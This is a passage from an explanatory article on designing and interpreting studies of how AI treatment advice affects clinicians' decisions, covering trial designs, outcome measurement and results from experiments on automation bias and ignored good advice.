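Researchers can instead run a parallel trial, in which they randomly assign clinicians to work with or without the AI and compare their final plans. Clinicians don't have to write an initial plan and then defend it, so the trial is closer to how people use a chatbot at work. But without initial plans, researchers can measure only the net effect. In the previous section's example of a clinician with 200 patients, they could find the net gain of 17 right plans, but not the 27 corrections and 10 harmful switches behind it. A parallel trial also needs more clinicians, because with only a few, one group could easily be more skilled by chance.

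The difference between the groups includes the effects of everything that comes with the AI, including extra time. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, physicians who had the model spent about two minutes longer on each case. The paper suggests that using it may have worked as a "time out" for considering the patient's situation. Adjusting for time reduced the GPT-4 group's advantage only from 6.5 to 5.4 percentage points. This suggests that extra time explains little of the advantage, but the adjustment can't settle the question, because the model itself changed how long physicians took, and a physician may spend longer on a case out of care or because she is confused. The paper therefore calls for a further control group of physicians who pause and consider alternatives without the model. This group would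 serve the same purpose in parallel trials as the second-look group does in before-and-after studies.

Comparing several kinds of advice deals with part of the problem. Sivaraman and colleagues randomised physicians to see one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or options to avoid. All three groups had AI output to read, so extra attention probably explains less of any difference between them. But this design can only show which kind of advice works better, not whether any of them is better than no advice.

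### Scoring the AI alone

An AI-alone arm lets researchers test whether the clinician's review raises or lowers the AI's accuracy. Adding one takes little extra work when the cases are written, because researchers can give the AI the same text and have the same graders mark its answers. Goh and colleagues ran each of their five cases through GPT-4 five times. Physicians using the model scored 0.9 points lower than the model alone, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 9.0 points lower to 7.2 points higher. The physicians' review could therefore have lowered or raised the score by several points.

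Such a comparison can also overstate how well the AI would perform in practice. In that trial, the research team wrote the prompts for the AI-alone answers, and a clinician in a hurry may get worse answers from the same model. A written case also gives the AI every relevant fact, whereas in a clinic someone first has to notice, for example, that a child is breathing fast.

### Making the suggestion right or wrong at random

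In ordinary use, an AI is likely to make mistakes on difficult cases, where clinicians make mistakes too. Researchers can break this link by randomising whether a clinician receives a correct or incorrect suggestion. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 diagnosis trial in Pakistan, randomised physicians to error-free or erroneous advice from a language model.

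A study that compares clinicians given right advice with clinicians given wrong advice also needs a group given no advice, to separate the benefit of right advice from the harm of wrong advice. Suppose clinicians choose the right plan in 80% of cases with right advice, 55% with wrong advice, and 70% with no advice. Right advice then improved their accuracy by 10 points, and wrong advice reduced it by 15. Without the no-advice group, readers could mistake the whole 25-point gap between the other two groups for the harm of wrong advice.

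The share of errors that clinicians catch depends heavily on which errors the researchers plant. A tenfold overdose is easier to catch than a standard drug suggested for a patient whose kidney failure the AI overlooked. Participants who see obviously wrong advice in half the cases may become more wary than they would be at work. Researchers also cannot ethically plant dangerous advice in the care of real patients.

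### Running the AI silently

In a silent deployment, the software generates a suggestion for each real patient and stores it without showing it to anyone. Researchers can then measure how often the AI and the clinicians disagree when the AI's advice hasn't influenced the clinicians. If the team later finds a stored warning about a dangerous dose, it will have to explain why nobody saw it. The clinicians can also still influence the AI if it reads their notes before making its suggestion. If a clinician has already written "likely viral", for example, the AI's suggestion to withhold antibiotics partly reflects her judgment.

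Silent running is much more useful when researchers randomly hide the suggestion in some cases and show it in others, because silent running alone can't show influence. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. An algorithm recommended for or against cash bail in each of 1,891 cases, but the judge saw the recommendation in only about half. The judge's decision agreed with hidden recommendations in 69.9% of cases and with visible ones in 75.5%, so seeing the recommendation accounted for less than 6 percentage points of the agreement.

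Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, show how to learn more from such figures. They call a decision "yielding" if the person would go against the recommendation without seeing it but follows it when it is shown, and "contrarian" if seeing it moves the person away from it. Suppose that showing an AI's advice on whether to prescribe raises agreement by 8 points and right decisions by 2 points. If no decision is contrarian, clinicians yielded in 8 of every 100 cases. Because right decisions rose by only 2 per 100, 5 of those switches were corrections and 3 were harmful. This calculation doesn't require clinicians to record an initial plan. It fails if there are more than two options, or if a suggestion makes some clinicians reconsider and choose something else, which Sivaraman and colleagues' sepsis experiment suggests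 can be common.

### Randomising by patient encounter or by clinician

When researchers show or hide the advice patient by patient, each clinician works under both conditions, so differences in skill between clinicians largely cancel out. *Evidence of a cognitive bias in the quantification of COVID-19 with CT* used this design in a working radiology department in 2022. For a random half of the scans, researchers switched off an AI that measured lung damage and displayed a notice in its place, so the radiologists knew when they were working without it. The radiologists had also used the software before the trial, so the comparison showed what happens when regular users lose the AI for one scan. Radiologists who had never used it might have measured the damage differently.

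Habits that form on advised patients carry over to the others. Wang and Baiocchi work out how far this can distort the result when clinicians gradually come to defer to the AI. In a long trial, the error in the estimated effect on right decisions approaches

−(1 − p) × (2μ − 1) × β

where p is the share of cases with advice, μ is how often the AI is right, and β is how much full exposure raises the clinician's chance of agreeing with visible advice. If p is 0.5, μ is 0.8 and β is 0.2, the trial understates the AI's benefit by 6 percentage points. Clinicians who see advice for half of their patients form only half the habit, and deferring to an AI that is right 80% of the time raises their accuracy in this model. With alert fatigue the error goes the other way. Clinicians in the trial meet fewer false alarms than they would in full use, so they stay more attentive, and the trial makes the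 AI look better than it will be.

Randomising by clinician is the usual choice, and it prevents a clinician's experience in one condition from affecting their decisions in the other. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials, just over half of them medical, and found that 69% randomised by decision-maker, 19% by decision and 4% by groups of decision-makers. Most of the rest did not randomise and had people decide first without the algorithm and then with it.

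Clinicians in the control group may hear about the AI's suggestions from colleagues or use a chatbot on their own phones. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists unsanctioned use of a model by the control group among the main threats to such trials. If an AI raises the share of correct plans from 60% to 75%, and a third of the control group secretly uses an equally good chatbot, the control group reaches 65% and the measured benefit falls from 15 points to 10. Clinicians can also affect each other through shared resources. If the AI's suggestions lead to more intensive care admissions, there may be no beds left for the control group's patients.

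Randomising whole clinics or hospitals limits both problems, though it leaves fewer units to compare. The guidelines also advise researchers to monitor who uses the AI and to fix the model version. If the supplier replaces the model halfway through, the trial's result will be an average across two different products.

Even a clean comparison between clinicians gives one average for an effect that may be changing. Only 51 of the 274 trials examined whether the effect changed with repeated use or lingered after people lost access. Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge", in which some clinicians always have the AI, some never do, some start at staggered times and some stop at staggered times. Researchers can then compare long-time users with people seeing the advice for the first time:

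overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

Suppose new users gain 8 points from the AI and long-time users gain 3. The habituation effect is −5 points, perhaps because long-time users have stopped checking the AI's suggestions or have started ignoring them. Researchers can also compare clinicians who lose the AI after months of use with clinicians who never had it. If those who lost it do worse, the AI has probably weakened their unaided skill.

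This design needs many clinicians. Wang and Baiocchi simulated decision-makers who deferred more to the AI over time. Their design estimated the overall effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation only with at least 175 decision-makers when past exposure had a large effect, and about 3,700 when it had a small one. The median trial in their review had 89 decision-makers. Their calculations also assume a fixed algorithm that gives one recommendation, so they don't apply to most chatbots.

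### When researchers see only the treatment given

An expert can mark any plan for a written case, including one that nobody chose, but with real patients, researchers see only the outcome of the treatment given. If the child with the cough takes amoxicillin and gets better, nobody learns whether she would have got better without it.

Ben-Michael and colleagues handle this with potential outcomes, a notation in which every patient has one outcome for each possible treatment, although researchers can see only one. Let D be 1 if the clinician prescribes an antibiotic and 0 if she doesn't. Let Y(0) be 1 if the child would get seriously worse without the antibiotic, and 0 if she would be fine. There are then two kinds of wrong decision:

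- a missed treatment, where Y(0) = 1 and D = 0
- a needless treatment, where Y(0) = 0 and D = 1

The treatment decision determines which outcomes researchers observe, which is called the selective labels problem. They can count missed treatments because those children go untreated and get worse. But they cannot count unnecessary treatments, because they never observe Y(0), the outcome a treated child would have had without treatment.

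Randomised display gets around part of it. Imagine a trial with 1,000 children in each group.

| | Suggestion hidden | Suggestion shown |
|---|---|---|
| No antibiotic, recovered | 570 | 665 |
| No antibiotic, got worse | 30 | 35 |
| Antibiotic given | 400 | 300 |

Showing the suggestion led to 5 more missed treatments. For needless treatments, the key is that chance alone decided which group each child joined. Apart from random variation, both groups contain the same number of children who would be fine without an antibiotic. If 95 more of them went untreated when clinicians saw the suggestion, 95 fewer must have received a needless antibiotic:

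change in needless treatments = −(change in untreated patients who did well)

The AI's advice thus prevented 95 needless treatments and caused 5 missed ones, a net gain of 90 right decisions per 1,000 children. We don't know how many of the 400 or the 300 treated children needed their antibiotic, but this comparison doesn't depend on that number. If a missed treatment is w times as bad as a needless one, the gain is 95 − 5w, so showing clinicians the advice is worthwhile when w is below 19.

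The AI alone is harder to judge, because no group of patients received whatever it recommended. When the clinician agreed with the AI, following the AI would have led to the same result. Suppose that in the group with visible suggestions they disagreed about 150 children. In 50 cases the AI recommended an antibiotic and the clinician gave none. Of these children, 45 recovered and 5 got worse, so the AI would have made 40 more errors than the clinician. In the other 100 cases the AI recommended against an antibiotic and the clinician gave one. The AI would have made 100 fewer errors than the clinician if none of these children needed it, and 100 more if all of them did.

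Overall, the AI alone would have made somewhere between 60 fewer errors and 140 more. The data alone can narrow this range only where the group with hidden suggestions adds information about similar children. The range shrinks as the clinician treats against the AI's advice less often. If the whole range lies on one side of zero, it shows whether the AI alone would make more or fewer errors, however wide it is. In the court data, the algorithm alone misclassified significantly more people than the judge did when the outcome was failing to appear in court or committing a new violent crime. Showing its recommendations to the judge did not significantly change the judge's error rate.

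Ben-Michael and colleagues name prescribing as a possible use of their method, and much of the method applies there. A hospital can randomise whether a suggestion appears while leaving every decision to the clinician. The method also requires no assumption about how clinicians decide, so it can be used even when some of their reasons are not recorded.

Three of its conditions are less likely to hold in a clinic than in a court. First, the advice must affect the patient only through the clinician's decision. A doctor who says "the computer agrees with me" may make the mother more likely to finish the course of amoxicillin, which would break this condition. Second, advice on one case must not alter decisions in later cases, a condition that is doubtful when a clinician uses the software all day. Third, some patients must receive a baseline option, such as no treatment. In septic shock, where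 the choice is between amounts of fluid and drugs, there may be no such option.

The method also defines the right decision by Y(0) alone, a limitation that Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge. A child with severe viral pneumonia may get worse with or without amoxicillin, yet the method would count prescribing it as correct. For treatment decisions, it matters more whether the drug changes the outcome. *A Causal Inference Approach for Evaluating Diagnostic Tests and AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) uses measures that account for this. One is whether an AI's output helps identify patients who gain more from a treatment, and another is whether patients do better when clinicians use that output. An AI could identify these patients very well and still leave their outcomes unchanged if clinicians were going to treat them anyway.

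### Who decides which plan was right

Randomisation makes the groups comparable, but it does not correct for a bad reference standard. Guidelines are the cheapest standard and the easiest to apply consistently, but they favour an AI that has learned them. Suppose a guideline recommends a drug that is unsafe for a patient with failing kidneys. If the AI suggests the drug and the clinician refuses it, the study records a justified refusal as a missed correction.

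A panel of experts can consider a patient's kidney function and can grade plans that nobody carried out, which avoids the selective labels problem, but its members still have to agree. Goh and colleagues' three graders agreed on 82% of the 400 answers they scored. Kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.90 for the easiest case to grade but only 0.58 for the hardest. Graders can also agree and all be wrong, and Goh and colleagues note that nobody had validated their scoring sheets outside the study.

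Graders face a further difficulty when the AI has helped write an answer. Its prose is fluent and thorough, and may reveal which group the physician was in. In Goh and colleagues' trial, answers scored about 0.3 points higher for each additional 100 characters. Adjusting for length reduced the GPT-4 group's advantage from 6.5 points to 3.7. The right figure is uncertain because the adjustment may also remove some of the AI's real benefit. If the model's output reminds a physician of a test the patient needs, the answer becomes both longer and better.

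It is safer to reduce each answer to a list of drugs, doses, tests and follow-up before grading, so that graders don't see the prose. In Sivaraman and colleagues' study, physicians picked from a grid of 14 to 16 treatments, and the expert panel rated the treatments, not the physicians' notes. Writing style could not influence the score, but nobody could get credit for a good idea that was missing from the grid.

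Crediting right answers without penalizing wrong ones creates a similar bias towards long plans. Suppose a scoring sheet lists ten worthwhile steps. A physician working alone proposes six of them and nothing else, and scores 6. A colleague with an AI proposes eight of them, plus five useless tests and a drug that interacts with the patient's blood thinner, and scores 8. If graders deduct a point for each unnecessary or harmful step, her score falls to 2. Goh and colleagues defend their use of credit-only scoring by citing medical licensing exams that do the same, and they capped the points for each question to limit the reward for long lists.

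Patient outcomes are what patients care about, and a plan's fluent wording does not bias them. Trials that use them need far more participants, because serious harm is rare and many things besides the plan affect recovery. A single recovery is weak evidence that the plan was right, so outcomes are most informative when averaged across randomised groups, where luck should be about equal.

| Design | What researchers can learn | How it can mislead |
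|---|---|---|
| Decide, see the suggestion, decide again | How often clinicians fix or spoil their own plans | The AI gets credit and blame for changes that a second look would have produced |
| The same, plus a second-look group | How many of those changes the AI caused | A request to think again may be a weaker prompt than a disagreement |
| Parallel groups with and without AI | The net effect of access to the AI | Corrections hide harmful switches, and extra time may explain part of the gain |
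| AI-alone arm | Whether the clinician's review adds accuracy or removes it | Careful prompts and tidy written cases flatter the AI |
| Suggestions made right or wrong at random | How much wrong advice harms and, with a no-advice group, how much right advice helps | Planted errors may be easier to spot, or more frequent, than real ones |
| Silent running | How often the AI and clinicians disagree before any influence | The AI may read notes that already contain the clinician's opinion |
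| Display randomised by patient encounter | How showing advice changes decisions and outcomes for real patients | Habits carry over from advised patients to the others |
| Randomisation by clinician, clinic or hospital | The effect of sustained use | Control clinicians may use AI anyway, and small trials may compare unequal groups |
| Staggered starts and stops | Whether the effect grows or fades, and whether clinicians lose skill | With too few clinicians, the estimates are very imprecise |

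## Experiments in which clinicians decide twice

Most studies that record a treatment decision before and after advice report only the net change. In an experiment for her 2012 thesis, which she published with Roudsari and Wyatt in 2014, Goddard also counted how many prescriptions got better and how many got worse. Her work predates chatbots, and the advice came from a simulated prescribing system that recommended a treatment without supporting information.

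### Prescriptions fixed and spoiled

Goddard had 26 British general practitioners (GPs) each work through 20 written cases online. For each case, the GPs typed a prescription, read the advice and then kept or changed the prescription. Goddard made the advice right in 70% of cases and wrong in 30%, in random order. Of the 520 prescriptions, 262 (50.4%) were right before the advice and 303 (58.3%) afterwards. The GPs corrected 68 wrong prescriptions and changed 27 right ones to wrong ones. Another 22 changes did not affect whether the prescription was right.

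Goddard reports that the GPs followed 27 of 156 pieces of wrong advice (17.3%). However, about half of the wrong advice went to GPs whose own prescription was already wrong, so it could not turn a right prescription into a wrong one. Her totals don't show which advice accompanied which initial prescription, but the pairing was random, so we can estimate the split. The estimate assumes that every correction followed right advice and every harmful switch followed wrong advice.

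| Initial prescription | Advice | Estimated cases | After the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 181 | 68 corrected, 113 still wrong |
| Right | Wrong | 79 | 27 spoiled, 52 still right |
| Wrong | Wrong | 77 | All still wrong |
| Right | Right | 183 | All still right |

On this estimate, the GPs accepted 38% of the right advice that could have helped them and 34% of the wrong advice that could have misled them, so they could barely tell right advice from wrong. Goddard reached the same conclusion from the fact that 28% of the changes that affected correctness were for the worse, close to the 30% of advice that was wrong.

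The GPs improved mainly because the simulator was correct more often than they were. At the same acceptance rates, advice that was correct less than about 48% of the time would have lowered their accuracy. Following the simulator every time would have given them 364 correct prescriptions, 61 more than they achieved.

The GPs tended to change the prescriptions they were less sure of. Their average initial confidence, on a six-point scale, was 3.76 for prescriptions they later changed and 4.5 for those they kept. Less experienced GPs changed more prescriptions. GPs who changed more prescriptions also tended to make more harmful switches (a correlation of 0.69). Four GPs called the simulator unreliable, but all four had changed at least two prescriptions, and two of them had made harmful switches.

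Goddard's marking probably inflated both the number of answers that changed from wrong to right and the number that changed from right to wrong. When a GP first named the right drug without a dose, Goddard marked that answer wrong if the GP added the right dose after the advice, but right if the GP followed advice to add a wrong dose. The participants may also have been unusual, because a mailing company emailed 3,005 GPs and only 23 clicked through to the study.

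### When the advice is right

In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested a language model on a single case. This study was separate from Goh's trial of GPT-4 on management questions. Fifty US physicians watched an actor play a retired patient who had felt tired and short of breath after a walk, and looked at the patient's electrocardiogram. They answered four multiple-choice questions on triage, risk and treatment, using any reference except a language model. After each of the first two answers, they read a prepared GPT-4 response, and after each of the last two, they could question the model themselves. Each time, they could then change their answer.

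Half of the physicians saw a white man read the script, and half saw a Black woman read the same script. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw the man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the woman. Both gains equal about 0.7 questions out of four. These are net gains, so they don't show how many right answers the physicians changed to wrong ones.

Many of the gains came from the triage question. Only 12% of physicians initially chose the right answer, which was to give full-dose aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Another 62% chose low-dose aspirin and an urgent stress test within two or three days, and 26% chose low-dose aspirin and a return visit in a week. Harmful switches were very unlikely on this question because only about six of the 50 physicians started with the right answer, and GPT-4 supported it by recommending the emergency department.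 The experiment is good evidence that physicians will replace a wrong plan with a better one, but weak evidence about how they handle bad advice.

The researchers also gave GPT-4 a text summary of the ECG, because it could not read the image at the time. The summary spelled out a subtle abnormality that some physicians seem to have missed on the image. Goh and colleagues doubt that this explains the benefit, because the patient would have fallen into the same risk category without the abnormality. Still, a physician who had missed it might have changed her plan after learning of it, even if the patient's risk score stayed the same.

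ChatGPT's advice for the same case changed over time. By May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test, which would have confirmed the wrong answer that most of the physicians had chosen.

The researchers also tested whether AI advice worsened bias by race or sex. The two groups improved by almost the same amount, with no statistically significant difference (p = 0.88). With 25 physicians in each group, though, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The patients differed in both race and sex, so opposite effects could have cancelled out. Both groups also read the same prepared responses to the first two questions, so GPT-4 could not treat the two patients differently there. The physicians did better with the Black woman from the start, whereas an earlier study with the same case had found bias in physicians' answers. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may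 have behaved differently because a researcher was watching them on a video call. The result is reassuring about this one case, but it is weak evidence about whether AI advice would worsen a bias that physicians actually had.

*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* asked emergency physicians, before and after they saw an AI's reading of a chest X-ray, whether they would order a CT scan. When physicians first missed a subtle case of collapsed lung, they chose to order a CT after the AI's alert about two-thirds of the time. The study included only cases in which the AI was right, so it could not measure how often a false alarm leads to a needless scan.

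### When there is no independent right answer

Cancer treatment studies have used real patients' records, which makes the cases more realistic but the decisions harder to grade. *Artificial intelligence treatment decision support for complex breast cancer among oncologists* (Xu, Sepulveda and colleagues, 2019) compared oncologists' choices with those of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that sorts cancer treatments by suitability. The 1,977 Chinese patients had metastatic breast cancer or a high risk of recurrence. In a follow-up published in 2020, ten oncologists chose treatments for these patients, looked at Watson's options and chose again.

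The clinicians changed 105 decisions (5%). The reasons they gave were Watson's treatment options (63%), patient details it highlighted (23%) and its reasoning (13%). Adherence to a leading US guideline rose by only 0.5%, or about ten patients if that figure is in percentage points. Most of the changes therefore either didn't affect adherence or cancelled each other out.

In the 2019 comparison, the oncologists and Watson agreed only about half the time, according to The Hospitalist. If they disagreed as often in the follow-up, the oncologists changed their minds in about one disagreement in ten. This low rate does not necessarily mean that they were stubborn. The 2019 investigators warned that a disagreement does not mean that one treatment is correct and the other is not. Without a separate judgement of each plan, we cannot tell how many of the unchanged decisions should have been changed.

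Expertise seems to strongly affect how clinicians respond to AI advice. In *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, breast cancer specialists changed 6.4% of their decisions after seeing Watson's advice, while oncologists who mainly treated other cancers changed about 39%. The share of acceptable choices rose from 75.5% to 95.3% among the non-specialists and fell from 89.7% to 88.5% among the specialists. However, a choice was acceptable if Watson had listed it as recommended or worth considering, so a non-specialist who switched to Watson's top choice was counted as making an acceptable one even if it was wrong for the patient. Non-specialists plausibly had more to learn from Watson, but their scores would have risen just as much if they had simply deferred to it.

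Tumour boards, panels of specialists who plan cancer treatment together, also change their decisions after seeing an AI's. COCIR, a European trade association, describes a study of 1,000 cases in which a board made its decisions before seeing those of IBM's Watson. The board then changed 136 of them (13.6%), most often because Watson had pointed to newer evidence. The account comes from IBM's Watson Health division, and neither the number of changes nor the board's reasons show whether the new plans were better. The review *Artificial intelligence as treatment support in breast cancer* describes a more informative result for a different system, built on guideline rules. When tumour boards changed a decision after using it, the new decision was better in 75% of cases and may have been worse or equally good in the rest.

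Drug doses in sepsis are even harder to grade, because experts don't agree on the right dose. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, described earlier, therefore measured only how far advice moved intensive care doctors' doses. It used the doses chosen by colleagues who saw no advice in place of a first decision. Each doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients in each: no advice, a chart of what other doctors had given in similar cases, the AI's doses, and the AI's doses with an explanation.

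The AI's suggested doses shifted fluid rates by an average of 85 millilitres an hour with an explanation and 90 without one. Vasopressor doses shifted by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute in both cases. The explanation therefore had no measurable added effect. With a chart of other doctors' doses, fluid rates shifted by 70 millilitres an hour, but this was not statistically significant. The researchers counted differences in either direction as positive, so even two groups without advice would have shown some shift by chance. The AI's influence is therefore probably smaller than 90 millilitres an hour.

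The explanation may have had so little effect because it didn't tell doctors why the dose suited the patient. The AI sorted patients into 750 groups and suggested a dose for each group, and the explanation listed the five features that best matched the patient to the group. Several participants said that these features made little physiological sense. A better explanation might have influenced them more, but that would help only if the suggested dose was right.

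The advice also did not reliably make doctors' doses more similar. Doses varied less between doctors when the recommendation was lower than what they gave without advice, but more when it was higher. A hospital that introduced such a system to standardise care might therefore see doses vary more for some patients.

### Is ignoring good advice the bigger failure?

In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) argue that clinicians ignoring good advice is a more common and more harmful problem than clinicians following AI blindly, which is the focus of much of the concern about medical AI. They pooled six diagnostic experiments in which more than 300 medical professionals read knee scans, spinal X-rays, ECGs and endoscopy images. The participants recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice, and then made a final diagnosis. In most of the studies, the advice was right about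 80% of the time.

Participants kept their own answer 72% of the time when the advice contradicted it. The paper's text and its table give somewhat different pooled estimates of bias. Both estimates, when converted into the rates used for the GPs, imply that participants accepted roughly a third of the right advice that contradicted them and 14% to 18% of the wrong advice. They were better than Goddard's GPs at telling good advice from bad, but they still rejected most of the advice that would have corrected their mistakes. Accuracy rose by 2 percentage points according to the abstract and 3.5 according to the results section.

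The spinal X-ray study was an exception. Its seven orthopaedic specialists accepted correct advice more often than they rejected it, and they improved by 9 points, the largest gain of the six. The simulated AI was less accurate than the specialists on average, but it was presumably right about some of the X-rays they had misread.

Cabitza and colleagues also report an "appropriate reliance" score of 28%, which they class as poor. That score makes clinicians look worse than they are. It is the share of all cases handled well, but a case in which the clinician and the AI are both right from the start counts only if the clinician becomes more confident. In the earlier example of 200 patients, a clinician who adopted all 45 right suggestions and refused all 25 wrong ones would score only 35%, unless her confidence also changed in cases where she and the AI had agreed. The separate rates for right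 and wrong advice are better evidence of under-reliance.

The closest comparison for treatment is Goddard's experiment, in which GPs missed an estimated 113 corrections and made 27 harmful switches. The difference is partly because the simulator was usually right, which gave the GPs many more chances to miss a correction than to be misled. If it had been right only 35% of the time, the same acceptance rates would have produced about equal numbers of the two errors.

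AI advice can plausibly be that poor. Sivaraman and colleagues tested their sepsis system on the records of 6,928 patients and found that its recommendations improved on the original clinicians' decisions overall but did significantly worse in complex cases. In the difficult cases they gave to physicians, its advice was optimal less than a third of the time. Clinicians might therefore make worse decisions when they ignore a system on routine patients or follow it on difficult ones.

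The cancer studies show another reason for caution, because refusing the AI's plan may leave the patient no worse off when both plans are acceptable. The breast cancer specialists rarely changed their plans, and changing them offered little gain even by Watson's own standard. CAMO-Net's *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing* (2025) reports that prescribers also made mostly similar decisions with and without the AI, and that they were able to recognise and ignore wrong recommendations. That is reassuring about harmful changes, but clinicians who rarely change their prescriptions may also miss good advice.

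Whether missed corrections do more damage than harmful switches depends on how badly each error harms patients. Goddard counted 113 missed corrections and 27 harmful switches, so the missed corrections would do more harm in total unless a harmful switch was, on average, more than about four times as bad. A dangerous drug or dose could easily be that much worse than a mildly unsuitable one, but Goddard marked prescriptions only as right or wrong. Her results support the claim that missed corrections are more common when the advice is fairly good, but they don't show which error harms patients more.

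### Second thoughts and first answers

Having clinicians decide twice shows the direction of each change, but the studies of the GPs, the chest-pain physicians and the ten oncologists had no comparison group that reconsidered without advice. In the reflection experiment described earlier, medical students changed 17% of their diagnoses without advice, while the oncologists changed 5% of their treatment decisions. Students making diagnoses are only loosely comparable to oncologists choosing treatments, but reconsidering without advice could account for much of the oncologists' 5%.

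Goddard's random mix of right and wrong advice helps a little to separate the effect of the advice from that of second thoughts. Right advice made corrections more likely and wrong advice made harmful switches more likely, so the advice clearly had an effect. If second thoughts alone had caused the changes, corrections would have been equally likely after right and wrong advice. It is unknown how many of the 68 corrections would have happened anyway.

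Asking clinicians why they changed their minds cannot reliably replace a comparison group. In the sepsis dosing experiment, how useful doctors rated the explanations was unrelated to how closely they followed the AI's doses. The oncologists' stated reasons may also fail to reflect what influenced them.

These experiments also don't measure what happens when clinicians see the suggestion first. Cabitza and colleagues call the tendency to stick with an initial answer "self-anchoring bias", and all six of their studies required participants to record an initial answer. This requirement may have caused some of the under-reliance they measured. Goddard's GPs were most likely to keep a prescription when they were confident in it, but a GP who reads the suggestion first may never choose a prescription independently.

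## Experiments that plant errors in the suggestion

By planting errors in a suggestion, researchers can measure its influence even when clinicians see it before they have formed a plan.

### A wrong label and a useless drug

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians the chance to discover that an AI was wrong. The 223 participants, recruited online, reported working as doctors. They decided whether to give a drug still under development to imaginary patients with an invented disease. Each patient carried a meaningless label, supposedly from an AI, that described them as either highly sensitive or not very sensitive to the drug. Each physician saw 60 patients, 30 with each label, and learned immediately after each decision whether the patient had recovered.

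In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether they were labeled "high-sensitivity" or "low-sensitivity". The 105 physicians treated 89% of the high-sensitivity patients but only 56% of the low-sensitivity ones. At those rates, a physician would see about five fewer recoveries among the 30 low-sensitivity patients than if they had treated both groups at the higher rate.

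In the second experiment, with another 118 physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of high-sensitivity patients and 37% of low-sensitivity patients. They then rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the right answer was 0. The average rating was 67.6 for high-sensitivity patients and 47.2 for low-sensitivity patients.

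The labels probably affected these ratings through the evidence that each physician collected. At the average treatment rates, a physician would have seen roughly this:

| Label | Treated | Of these, recovered | Untreated | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High sensitivity | 23.5 | 16.4 | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| Low sensitivity | 11.0 | 7.7 | 19.0 | 13.3 |

A physician thinking back on the patients who recovered after treatment will recall about 16 with the high-sensitivity label and 8 with the low-sensitivity label, and may conclude that the drug works, especially for high-sensitivity patients. To see that it does nothing, she has to compare treated and untreated patients with the same label. If she has followed the label in deciding whom to treat, she has only six or seven untreated high-sensitivity patients for that comparison.

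The small number of patients doesn't fully explain the ratings, though. A physician who did the comparison properly could easily be off by 20 points by chance. Because the scale stops at 0, errors of that size would produce an average rating of about 8, far below 47 or 68.

It is less clear how much of the overrating the AI caused, because no group treated patients without labels. Physicians rated the useless drug 47 even for patients whose label discouraged its use. People often credit a treatment when most patients would have recovered anyway, so these physicians might have overrated the drug without any AI. Only the 20-point gap in ratings between the two labels clearly came from the classification. The physicians also saw the label before they decided, and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians defer more when they see an AI's answer first.

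Vinas and colleagues concede that following the label may have been reasonable, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease and had no patient history to consult. This is a fair defence of the physicians' first few prescriptions, but a weaker one of their ratings, which they gave after seeing the results in 60 patients.

### What right advice gains and wrong advice costs

Clinicians can draw on more of their own knowledge when the disease and the drugs are real. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 US clinicians, nearly 90% of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for written cases (*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, 2021). Each clinician saw 5 cases without advice and 12 with a simulated AI recommendation, which was wrong in a third of the 12. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused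 by high blood pressure. Guidelines rank that drug lower for such patients. Five experts had scored 24 antidepressants for each case, from 0 for a poor choice to 1 for the best.

The clinicians scored 0.357 on average without advice, 0.384 with correct advice and 0.299 with wrong advice. Only the drop with wrong advice was statistically significant. Across all the cases with advice they averaged 0.356, so the advice made almost no difference overall, although someone who always followed it would have scored 0.667.

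This null result depends on the researchers' mix of right and wrong advice. Each right recommendation added 0.027 on average and each wrong one subtracted 0.058, so the effects cancel out when about 68% of recommendations are right, close to the 67% the researchers had set. If the same effects held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, clinicians would gain about 0.02. That gain is small, and it is very uncertain because the true benefit of right advice could be zero.

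The responses from clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning cast doubt on the data. They chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, against 34% for those with no familiarity. Picking at random among the 24 drugs would match the recommendation about 4% of the time. Clinicians with more familiarity also chose worse drugs, yet they were more confident and rated the recommendations as more useful. Jacobs and colleagues recruited through social media over two days and paid each participant with a $20 gift card, so some people may have clicked through without reading. If so, the study understates how much both right and wrong advice would affect an attentive clinician.

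The effects were much larger in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues. They gave 120 Australian medical students, all in the last two years of their degree, nine scenarios, each with a list of drugs to prescribe. One drug on each list was dangerous for the patient. In three scenarios the software flagged it. In three others the software missed it and flagged a safe drug instead, and the remaining three had no software check.

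| Software | Students missed the dangerous drug | Students withheld the safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Working | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Faulty | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Working software prevented about 41 missed dangers per 100 scenarios. Faulty software added 29 missed dangers and 57 needlessly withheld drugs. If both kinds of error count equally, the software would have to work in more than about two-thirds of scenarios for students to do better with it than without it. If only missed dangers count, the threshold is about 41%.

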